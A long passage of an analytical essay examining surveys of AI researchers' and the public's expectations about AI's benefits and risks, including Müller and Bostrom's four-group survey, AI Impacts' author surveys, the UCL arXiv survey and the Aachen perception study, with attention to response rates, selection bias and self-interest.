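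The AGI audience gave the highest probability of existential catastrophe, even though its members were trying to build HLMI and their careers depended on it more directly than anyone else's in the survey. That is hard to explain if experts' hopes simply reflect their interests. It also gave a higher probability of an extremely good outcome than the most cited authors did, and put 52% on the two extremes combined, compared with their 28%. If commitment to the field distorted the AGI audience's judgment, it seems to have made them overrate how much AGI would matter, rather than how much good it would do.

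The Greek researchers and the most cited authors seem more to have given their own field the benefit of the doubt, since they thought good outcomes about three times as likely as bad ones. They had careers in AI to protect, but they also knew the technology well, and many may never have thought seriously about a machine that could do most jobs. The survey does not show which of these factors explain their optimism.

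### How the mix of groups sets the result

The overall figure is an average of the group figures, weighted by the number of people who answered:

$$\bar{p} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\, p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the average answer in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of its members who answered, and $N$ is 170. Depending on the weights, the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome can be anywhere from 19% to 36%. The weights in the published figure came from the response rates. The AGI audience received 20% of the invitations and supplied 42% of the answers, while the Greek association received 46% of the invitations and supplied 15% of the answers.

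The abstract of *Future progress in artificial intelligence* puts the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, based on the published 31%. Giving each group equal weight lowers this to 28%. It would have been 25% if all four groups had responded at the same rate and the respondents were typical of their groups. Counting only the Greek researchers and the most cited authors gives 20%. With the same changes, the probability of an extremely bad outcome falls proportionally more, from 18% to 14%, 12% and 7% respectively. The combined probability of good outcomes changes less, rising from 52% to 54%, 56% and 60%.

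None of these weightings is correct. Equal weights make a Greek professional association a quarter of the combined result, which is no more sensible than giving the keenest audience the most weight. The four groups together don't represent any population of interest, so the separate group figures are more useful than the total.

People quoted the total, however, and it led to an argument that confused predictions of when advanced AI would arrive with judgments of its value. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article claiming that most experts did not see superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a threat. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* shows that his evidence was a single question about when it would arrive, which 80 of 193 fellows of a leading AI association had answered. Two-thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Allan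 Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They added that more than half of the most cited authors in the earlier survey had given a bad outcome at least a 15% chance.

### The people who refused

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would not reply, and their invitation urged such people to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 philosophy conference, declined anyway. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. His reply shows how a survey loses sceptics, since he had strong, well-informed views on the subject and declined because of them.

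Some sceptics did answer the survey. Of the 170 respondents, 28 said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%, and about 18% said that no method would ever contribute to it.

To find out what non-respondents thought, the pollsters picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to answer. Three replied. The one from the philosophy conference expected HLMI decades later than that group's median. The two highly cited authors gave, on average, an even chance of HLMI by about 2025, while their group's median was 2050. Müller and Bostrom concluded that the replies did not support the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence.

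Three answers would settle little even if they had agreed. The other 25 people did not reply even when pressed, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire was probably among them. Those who answered after a personal email were more likely busy than hostile. Before the check, 62% of the people invited from these two groups had not answered. If the 28 are treated as a random sample of those people, the check reduces the share whose views are unknown only to about 55%. It also left out the Greek association, where nine in ten had not replied. The paper compares the late replies with the others only on dates, so the check provides no evidence on whether the missing people were more or less hopeful about AI's effects.

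In the 2011 poll, Sandberg and Bostrom found that the later respondents expected a 10% chance of human-level AI, the more probability they gave to a neutral outcome. The correlation was 0.8, one of only three in the data that remained significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested. If the same is true of people like Dreyfus, a survey that leaves them out will miss mostly neutral answers and overstate both the hopes and the fears of experts. The AGI audience, which had the fewest sceptics, also gave the lowest probability of a neutral outcome.

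The invitation may have put off some people who were hopeful about AI too. The letter to the most cited authors said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Authors who thought the dangers were imaginary therefore had a reason not to respond.

### What the audience does to dates

Most of the other evidence on conference audiences is about when HLMI will arrive. In the four-group survey, the median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2040 in the AGI audience, 2048 in the philosophy audience, and 2050 in both of the other groups. The overall median was 2040, the same as the AGI audience's. Respondents also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI. The AGI audience's median was 90% and the other groups' medians were between 50% and 60%, but the published overall figure was 75%.

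A different audience could give very different answers. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked 50 years of AI research, participants voted on the earliest date by which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 were for "more than 50 years" and 50 for "never". Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that the AGI audience had dominated the four-group survey, and put the survey's HLMI question to authors from two general AI conferences instead. Their median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2061. The AGI audience can't account for all of the difference between the two surveys, because the Greek researchers and the most cited authors, who were separate groups in the earlier one, each gave a median of 2050.

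AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares people's public statements about when human-level AI would arrive. Among statements made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, based on only 13 and 16 statements. This 18-year gap is about twice the gap in the four-group survey, perhaps because people who volunteer predictions are a more extreme selection than people who answer a questionnaire. Michie's survey results are consistent with this explanation. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Kaj Sotala counts 46 of Michie's 63 respondents who expected adult-level AI to take 50 years or more, later than most published predictions.

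AI Impacts treats this gap as a ceiling on the bias from self-selection into AGI research. It also estimates that AI researchers' dates may be too early by up to several more decades compared with everyone else's. That estimate is especially shaky because "everyone else" in the data since 2000 is about a dozen people, half of them futurists. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, tried to tell from the shape of the distributions whether the gap came from selection, overconfidence about one's own project or real expertise, but found that all three would produce much the same curves.

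In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by approaching random attendees at three AI conferences. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the other two, even after adjustment for occupation, region and gender.

These estimates of the bias in dates don't apply to opinions about value. In the four-group survey, the AGI audience expected AGI sooner than the most cited authors did but was less hopeful about its effects. It gave good outcomes a probability of 53%, seven points less than those authors did, and gave bad outcomes 15 points more. A pollster who replaced that audience with authors from general AI conferences, as later surveys did, would therefore expect later forecasts and more hopeful respondents.

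## AI Impacts' surveys of published AI researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts began surveying people chosen for having published technical papers, whether or not they had attended a meeting about the future of AI. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) set out to survey everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 responded.

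A list of authors is less filtered by opinion than an audience, and it lets the pollster look up the people who didn't answer.

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys gave an extremely bad outcome a lower chance than conference audiences did, as one would expect. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI conference audience gave it an average chance of 24%, and the most cited authors gave it 8%. The average in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 9%, although its definition of HLMI was stricter.

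A list of authors gives a student with one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, so it still isn't a neutral sample of the field. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less.

### What the authors expected

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from those two conferences and four other venues. Grace and colleagues also report a separate 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, led by Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey. The last two columns of the table show the median probability of each extreme outcome.

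| Survey | Venues | Answers | Response rate | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 (Zhang) | 2 | 524 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

AI Impacts asked about HLMI's effects in the same way as Müller and Bostrom. It gave rapid growth in human flourishing as its example of an extremely good outcome and human extinction as its example of an extremely bad one.

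In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but few were sure. Nearly half of these respondents, about a third of the whole sample, also saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, one as bad as extinction. Most of them would probably have counted simply as optimists on a question like Pew's, which allows one answer on a scale from "very positive" to "very negative".

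The median chance of an extremely good outcome was still 20% in Zhang's survey, so the fall to 10% probably came between 2019 and the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Pay and investment in AI were growing in those years, so researchers should have become more optimistic if their views simply followed their self-interest. But the surveys didn't follow the same people, and more doubters may have joined the field as it grew quickly. The wording may also matter, since AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes Zhang's question as similar but not identical.

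A fourth round took place in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which doesn't suggest a return to the hopes of 2016.

Most respondents to the 2023 survey thought people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely from misunderstanding AI research: 11% said "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". They may be right, because AI researchers hear many confused fears about their work, or they may favor this explanation because it is the most comfortable one for criticism of their own field. Many respondents shared the worry, though. If 55% blamed misunderstanding and 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, at least 13% must have done both.

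Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose faster progress, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. If respondents had been thinking mainly of their careers, more would presumably have chosen faster progress. Seventy percent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from about half in 2016. This is weaker evidence of impartiality than it seems, because AI researchers would receive much of the funding.

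The share of respondents who gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. This might be because some people left the 2022 survey early. Only 559 of the 738 respondents that year answered the question about HLMI's effects, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If one in fifteen of the 179 who didn't answer had given 10% or more, the 2022 figure would also have been 38%. But the loss of unworried people should then have raised the 2022 answers to other questions about extinction too, and the averages for those hardly changed between the two years. A real change of opinion, or something else that affected answers to this question, seems at least as likely.

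### What a 15% response rate leaves open

The worst-case bounds on the share of people contacted in 2023 who were hopeful are about 10% and 95%. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the 15,681 non-respondents outnumber the respondents by more than five to one.

The next table shows how strongly an opinion would have to affect participation to change each of three results. Its last three columns give the true share of people who hold the opinion if they were half as likely, 1.5 times as likely or twice as likely to answer as everyone else. All figures are percentages.

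| Opinion | Among respondents | Worst-case range | Half as likely | 1.5 times as likely | Twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes likelier than bad | 68 | 10–95 | 81 | 59 | 52 |
| At least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 58 | 9–94 | 73 | 48 | 41 |
| At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 38 | 6–91 | 55 | 29 | 23 |

The finding that most researchers are hopeful is fairly robust, because it would fail only if hopeful researchers were more than twice as likely to answer as their colleagues. The median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes is less robust. If researchers who gave at least 5% were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, they would be a minority of the field and the true median would be below 5%.

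AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's 2025 reply to critics, emphasizes that the median is at least 5% in every year, in every group and for every version of the question. This consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because a median can stay at 5% while opinions on either side of it shift a good deal. People tend to answer in round numbers, and on the extinction questions the 45th percentile was also 5%.

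### Who the missing people were

In its most thorough check, in 2023, the team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about sex, region, citations, employer and the year each person began a doctorate. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

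Missing groups bias the result only if they hold different opinions. The paper's appendix gives the median probability of each outcome for several groups of respondents:

| Outcome (median, %) | Industry | Academia | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America | Had thought more about the subject | Had thought less about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
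| Good | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bad | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Industry researchers were a little more hopeful than academics, as in Pew's survey, and just as worried about the worst outcomes. A stake in AI companies could explain this small difference. Because industry researchers were underrepresented, the survey probably makes the field look slightly less hopeful than it is.

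Researchers who had studied in Asia gave extinction a higher median probability than others did (10% rather than 5%) when asked about it directly. AI Impacts concludes from this that an unbiased survey would make AI look riskier. But the same researchers also gave higher probabilities to good outcomes, so including more of them would raise the estimates for both good outcomes and extinction.

Grace and colleagues say that seniority made little difference to expectations of disaster. That is true when seniority is measured by citations. Among respondents with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% for the whole sample. Time in the field seems to matter more, since the share was 54% among respondents with at least five years' experience, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. More experienced researchers may know better,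 may have more invested in the field, or may have stayed because they never worried. Since senior researchers answered less often, the survey may overstate worry by a percentage point or two.

The 2016 survey included a similar check of 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. Some of the differences weren't small, though the team described them that way. Non-respondents had been in the field for 11.1 years on average, compared with 8.6 for respondents, and had 65% more citations. Women were 10% of non-respondents and 5% of respondents.

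These comparisons can rule out some errors. For example, they show that the hopeful majority doesn't result from industry researchers being overrepresented. But they can't show whether hopeful or worried people are overrepresented within each group.

The comparison of venues has the same weakness. Grace and colleagues report that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had opinions very similar to those of authors from the four added venues, but the comparison they print covers only dates, with the two groups' forecasts for HLMI differing by about three months. Groups can agree on dates and still disagree about value, as Müller and Bostrom's results showed. Even agreement on both would show only that the choice among these six venues mattered little, and all six mainly publish technical work.

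### The charge that worried people answered

Most critics of these surveys think they exaggerate fear rather than hope. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the 2023 round. One is that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another is that the questions lead respondents towards catastrophic answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many reflected an "AI-doomer" point of view. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction named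 no mechanism for it.

If these critics are right, more than 68% of all researchers are hopeful, and the gap between researchers and the public is wider than it appears.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, and it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias to please people who wanted bias. This is a good reply to the suspicion that the team rigged its results, but a weaker one to the complaint about the survey's choice of topics, because funders who fear extinction can support people who already want to ask about it.

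The question about HLMI's effects is balanced, with two good outcomes, two bad ones and a neutral one. Dietterich objects that respondents had to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible cannot say so in that question, and may answer carelessly or decline the survey. It is unclear whether losing such people makes the results too optimistic or too pessimistic.

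Surveys by other organisations partly test whether AI Impacts' reputation attracted pessimistic respondents. Grace and colleagues cite The Generation Lab's 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. The question is different and the sample is small, but the 72% is close to AI Impacts' 68%. They also cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of that survey's target population took part, so it may have had selection bias too.

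### Checks that bear on opinions

People can refuse a survey because of its questions only if they have some idea what the questions are. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It named some of the team and linked to earlier rounds, so people who knew AI Impacts' work, as Dietterich evidently did, could guess that the survey would ask about risk, but most people on the list probably couldn't.

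Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 2,704 answered the question about HLMI's effects. Worst-case bounds for this group put the hopeful share between 56% and 74%, so most of them were hopeful regardless of how the other 566 would have answered. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the 82% of invitees who never opened the survey, but the vague invitation gave them little reason to stay away because of their opinions.

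Some of the researchers who didn't respond were surely just busy. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that this leaves a survey with more junior people and more people who are keen to be heard. The citation figures are consistent with her suspicion about junior people. She also criticised the choice of venues, which, unlike Pew's, leaves out conferences on AI ethics.

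In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Each version got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. If worried researchers had been responding out of sympathy with such warnings, the institute's logo should have attracted more of them. But Grace admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, and a logo could have changed who responded without changing the response rate, by attracting some people and putting off as many others.

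The strongest check concerns how much respondents had thought about the subject. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the team argues that people with an ideological interest in AI's future can't have been a large part of the sample. But this figure makes the sample look more detached than it was, because about 40% of respondents chose either "a great deal" or the next answer down, "a lot", which meant having thought enough to have one's own views.

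AI Impacts has a better argument, which relies on excluding everyone who had thought about the subject even moderately. Among the rest, who had at most discussed it a few times, the median probability of extinction or something similar was still 5%. Someone who has hardly ever thought about a question is unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about it. The medians for HLMI's effects also differ little between people who had thought about the subject more and those who had thought about it less. This is evidence that interest in the topic didn't produce respondents' hopes or fears.

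One table in the appendix to the 2023 paper seems to contradict this. It shows that 71% of people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These percentages can't be right. They would mean that about 1,000 people in the two groups gave such answers, but only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave 10% or more, which leaves almost none among the other 970 respondents. The next table also gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Answers to the direct question about extinction are more believable, with a median of 9% among people who had thought a lot and 5% among those who had thought little.

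Excluding enthusiasts from the analysis doesn't correct for the absence of people who declined because they disliked the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they declined. Only 12 people used it, and two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to distract from existing problems. Grace guesses from this that opinion might account for something like 10% of refusals, and thinks even that is unlikely.

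If 10% of non-respondents had been objectors, there would have been about 1,570 of them in 2023. If all of them gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%. The hopeful share would be 71% if all the objectors were hopeful and 62% if none were. So Grace is right that this many objectors would change the results only a little. But the 10% estimate is weak because it is based on two people.

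### Asking the people who refused

The 2023 pilot had two groups of about 1,000 people each and offered payment to only one. Comparing their answers could have shown whether people who respond only for money are less hopeful or less worried than volunteers. The team soon offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid group, so a clean comparison was possible for only a few days. Pollsters also often compare early answers with late ones, on the theory that people who need several reminders resemble people who never answer. The 2023 paper reports neither comparison.

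In discussing the survey's remaining limitations, Grace mentions a stronger test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see what difference it makes. This would work best with a random sample of people who had already refused. Offering $500 each to 200 of them would cost at most $100,000, about as much as the team says it spent on rewards. Suppose 60% accepted and 68% of those were hopeful, as in the original sample. The worst-case range for the whole list would shrink from 10–95% to about 45–79%, with a further margin of about eight points because the follow-up sample is small. If only 40% of those who accepted were hopeful, the best estimate for the field would be about 44%, and the hopeful majority in the original sample would be a result of who answered.

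## Surveys that ask researchers and the public about benefits and risks separately

Pew asked for a single overall rating of AI's effects, and AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes. Answers to such questions can't show why someone is hopeful. An expert who expects enormous benefits and serious harm may choose "positive", and so may one who expects modest benefits and hardly any harm.

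Asking about benefits and risks separately helps to test whether experts are optimistic about AI simply because they like their field. People tend to see a technology they find useful as safe and one they find dangerous as useless, and psychologists often explain this by a general feeling about the technology that influences both judgments. If such a feeling explained experts' optimism, they should expect more benefit and less risk than the public does. If they differ from the public only on benefits, there must be another explanation. They may know of uses that other people haven't heard of. Self-interest could also raise their estimates of benefits without lowering their estimates of risks, because researchers have to explain in every grant application what their work is good for, while warning about its dangers does them little harm and may even bring in funding.

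### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who had posted papers on arXiv, a site where scientists share papers, often before journals have reviewed them. The team, from University College London (UCL), collected 43,325 papers in four AI categories, posted between January 2020 and February 2024, and identified 165,226 authors. In June and July 2024 it emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment. This group is broader than a list of conference authors because it includes scientists who use AI in other subjects and social scientists who study it. Even so, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

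The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the results come from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those invited. With so few answers, the worst-case bounds are useless. Still, non-response would have to be very uneven to overturn the main result. Only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. For the true share among researchers to be 28%, those who held this view would have to be about a quarter as likely to answer as other researchers. A survey from UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation seems more likely to attract worried researchers than to put them off.

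The UCL team copied several questions from the earlier survey of the public (all figures are percentages):

| Opinion | Researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks | 87 | 57 |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9 | 28 |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1 | 36 |

The 87% includes many neutral answers. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks and 33% saw the two as about equal.

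The last row has the widest gap, but it is poor evidence of bias. Anyone who knows of one useful application will reject the statement that AI *could not* have a positive impact, and researchers know of many. Members of the public who agreed with it may have meant that they didn't expect to gain anything themselves.

Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Both groups most often chose the same three from a list of possible negative impacts of AI. Among researchers, 77% chose false information, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. Researchers' fourth most common choice was reduced social contact, while the public's was worse customer service. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, while the public sample came from one country and was surveyed a year earlier. However, UK-based researchers gave much the same answers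 as the rest.

People can choose the same harms from a list without being equally worried about them. A survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, is more informative about how worried people are. The researchers sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into five groups by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About 8% of the invited scientists responded.

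| Group | AI scientists (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Ambivalent (high risk and high benefit) | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Sceptical | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Ambiguous | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Presumably the positive group saw high benefits and low risks, and the sceptical group saw the reverse. If so, about 62% of scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits, while 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. If scientists saw more benefits because of a general liking for AI, they should also have been less likely than the public to see high risks.

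The UCL respondents also tended to reject positions that might have helped their field grow. About 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, while 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators. In a separate UK poll, 37% of the public wanted explicit permission, but 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding the "don't know" answers, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

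A university researcher gives up little by wanting to restrain companies, and most respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence on the direction of AI research. The industry researchers' answers on training data are therefore better evidence of impartiality than the academics'. On other questions, industry researchers did lean toward their own interests. They were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of academics. But they were also slightly more likely to name job losses (9% vs. 7%) and hype (7% vs. 4%).

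### What researchers worry about most

The UCL survey also included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each reply. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and 1.4% said nothing worried them.

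The ranking depends on how finely the coders divided the subject. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), the worry that AI won't do what people want, separately from existential risk. Three more categories partly overlap with these: advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). All five together would cover at most 12% of replies, still a minority but about as many as the largest single category. Karanam, the survey's main coder, similarly writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. She also found that the share naming existential risk was the same in academia and industry.

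O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a correction to surveys that ask for the probability of disaster, especially AI Impacts' questions about extinction. They object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hide how uncertain and divided they are, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The last objection is the strongest, because someone whose main fear is that a few companies will control AI can't express that fear as a probability of extinction.

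The open question also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure how worried respondents are. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near certainty of more fake news could reasonably name either as the main worry, so the 3.4% doesn't contradict AI Impacts' median of 5%. Surveys that ask for probabilities can reveal disagreement as well as those that ask for answers in words, if they publish the full range of answers and not just the median.

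Nearly a quarter of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that describing the problem this way blames the users and treats the technology and its makers as neutral. It is a comfortable view for researchers, who can admit that harm will happen while still giving their field the benefit of the doubt. The survey can't show whether this view is correct. Smaller groups blamed the technology or the people behind it, including the 4.0% who worried about errors and unreliability, the 3.8% who worried that nobody understands how the models work, and the 3.2% who disliked the profit motive.

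Belief in the power of the technology seems to increase both hope and fear. About half of the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than the others to see more benefits than risks and to want fast development, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who rejected the idea). The AGI conference audience in Müller and Bostrom's survey similarly gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

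The UCL team concludes that its results support the saying that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are the least sure about it. But the public is further from AI than researchers are and much less enchanted by it, which suggests the opposite. The saying may still be true of investors, managers or politicians, whom the survey didn't include. Comparing researchers who build AI systems with those who only use them would be a fairer test.

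### The Aachen study

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value*, measured how much risk and benefit people saw in AI. A journal published the study in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The team, from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, wrote 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for how likely the scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for the participant personally, how harmful it was for society, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall, which the team called "value".

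It compared 119 academics with 1,100 members of the German public. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100:

| Rating | Academics | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 | +12.5 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | −15.4 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | +20.5 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 | +15.7 |

The academics saw more benefit and less risk than the public, as we would expect if they generally liked the field. Their average rating of AI's value was still slightly negative, but that means little by itself because the average depends on how many gloomy scenarios the team wrote.

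The academics were not more optimistic than the public about every scenario. They thought it more likely that AI would improve people's health, and less likely that it would destroy humanity or escape human control. But they also thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people, which reflects badly on the technology itself.

Among the public, people who saw more benefit in AI usually saw much less risk (a correlation of −0.64). The link was weaker among the academics (−0.30), so an overall feeling for or against AI seems to have influenced the public's ratings more than the academics'. The academics could still be biased, because if they all liked AI to the same degree, that would shift the whole group's ratings without creating any correlation within it.

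### How much weight each group gave to risk

To find out how people combine risk and benefit into an overall verdict, Brauner and colleagues used linear regression. They took each person's average ratings and looked for the equation that best predicted value ($V$) from risk ($R$) and benefit ($B$):

$$V = a + b_R R + b_B B$$

The weight $b_R$ shows how much value changes when perceived risk rises by one point and benefit stays the same, and $b_B$ does the same for benefit. The constant $a$ is the value that someone would give who rated both as neutral. With the ratings rescaled to run from −1 to +1, the results were:

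$$\text{Academics:}\quad V = -0.101 - 0.195R + 0.623B$$

$$\text{Public:}\quad V = -0.036 - 0.361R + 0.703B$$

A ten-point increase in perceived risk was associated with a fall in value of about two points among academics and 3.6 points among the public. Academics weighted benefit about three times as heavily as risk, and the public weighted it about twice as heavily.

Academics were more positive than the public about AI's value because they perceived more benefit and less risk, not because they weighed these differently. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the academics' equation gives a value of −20, practically the same as the public's actual rating. Putting the academics' averages into the public's equation gives a value of about zero, slightly higher than the academics' actual rating of −4. The academics' lower weight on risk made them more positive, but the lower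 constant in their equation more than offset this. Depending on which group's weights one uses, benefit accounts for between 72% and 81% of the part of the gap due to perceptions, and risk accounts for the rest.

The lower weight academics gave to risk could reflect bias, if they notice a danger but don't count it against something they like. It could also be reasonable, if they believe that engineers or regulators can deal with the dangers. The wording may also matter, because the regression used *personal* risk, and someone judging whether a development would be good overall may reasonably give little weight to their own exposure. The team also asked about risk to society but left it out of the analysis because it was so strongly correlated with personal risk.

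Part of the difference may be statistical. Risk and benefit predicted 82% of the variation in value among the public but only 55% among the academics, so the academics either considered other things or answered less consistently. Inconsistent answers about risk would make its weight look smaller than it is. Based on the published standard errors, the academics' weight on risk could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.31, so "three times" is a very loose estimate. Still, the difference from the public's weight is about 2.5 standard errors, which chance alone probably wouldn't produce.

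### Who the Aachen experts were

The team first wrote to people in its own academic networks, including partners in joint projects and funding proposals. It then added authors and conference presenters whose addresses were public, and it asked everyone to forward the invitation. It contacted about 450 people, 139 got past the first page of the survey, and 119 remained after the team removed unsuitable or careless respondents. Because of the forwarding, nobody can calculate a response rate. A sample recruited through the team's acquaintances and their contacts tends to contain people with similar views, so 119 such answers are less informative than 119 independent ones would be. Partners in AI funding proposals also have a stake in AI.

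Brauner and colleagues describe their experts as elites who shape AI, but 62 of the 119 rated themselves below "expert", including 11 who claimed only basic knowledge. Half had worked on AI for five years or less. If knowledge makes people more hopeful about AI, the 57 who called themselves experts or authorities should differ more from the public than the other 62 do. Anyone can check this using the team's public data, although with such small groups only a large difference would show up.

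The academics were also more often male than the public sample (78% against 48%) and younger (median age 36.5 against 51), and the regressions don't adjust for either difference. In Pew's survey, adjusting for sex removed about a sixth of the gap between experts and the public, so a similar correction here might reduce the differences somewhat. The academics answered in English and the public in German, so small differences in meaning could also have affected the answers.

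### Do researchers see less risk than the public?

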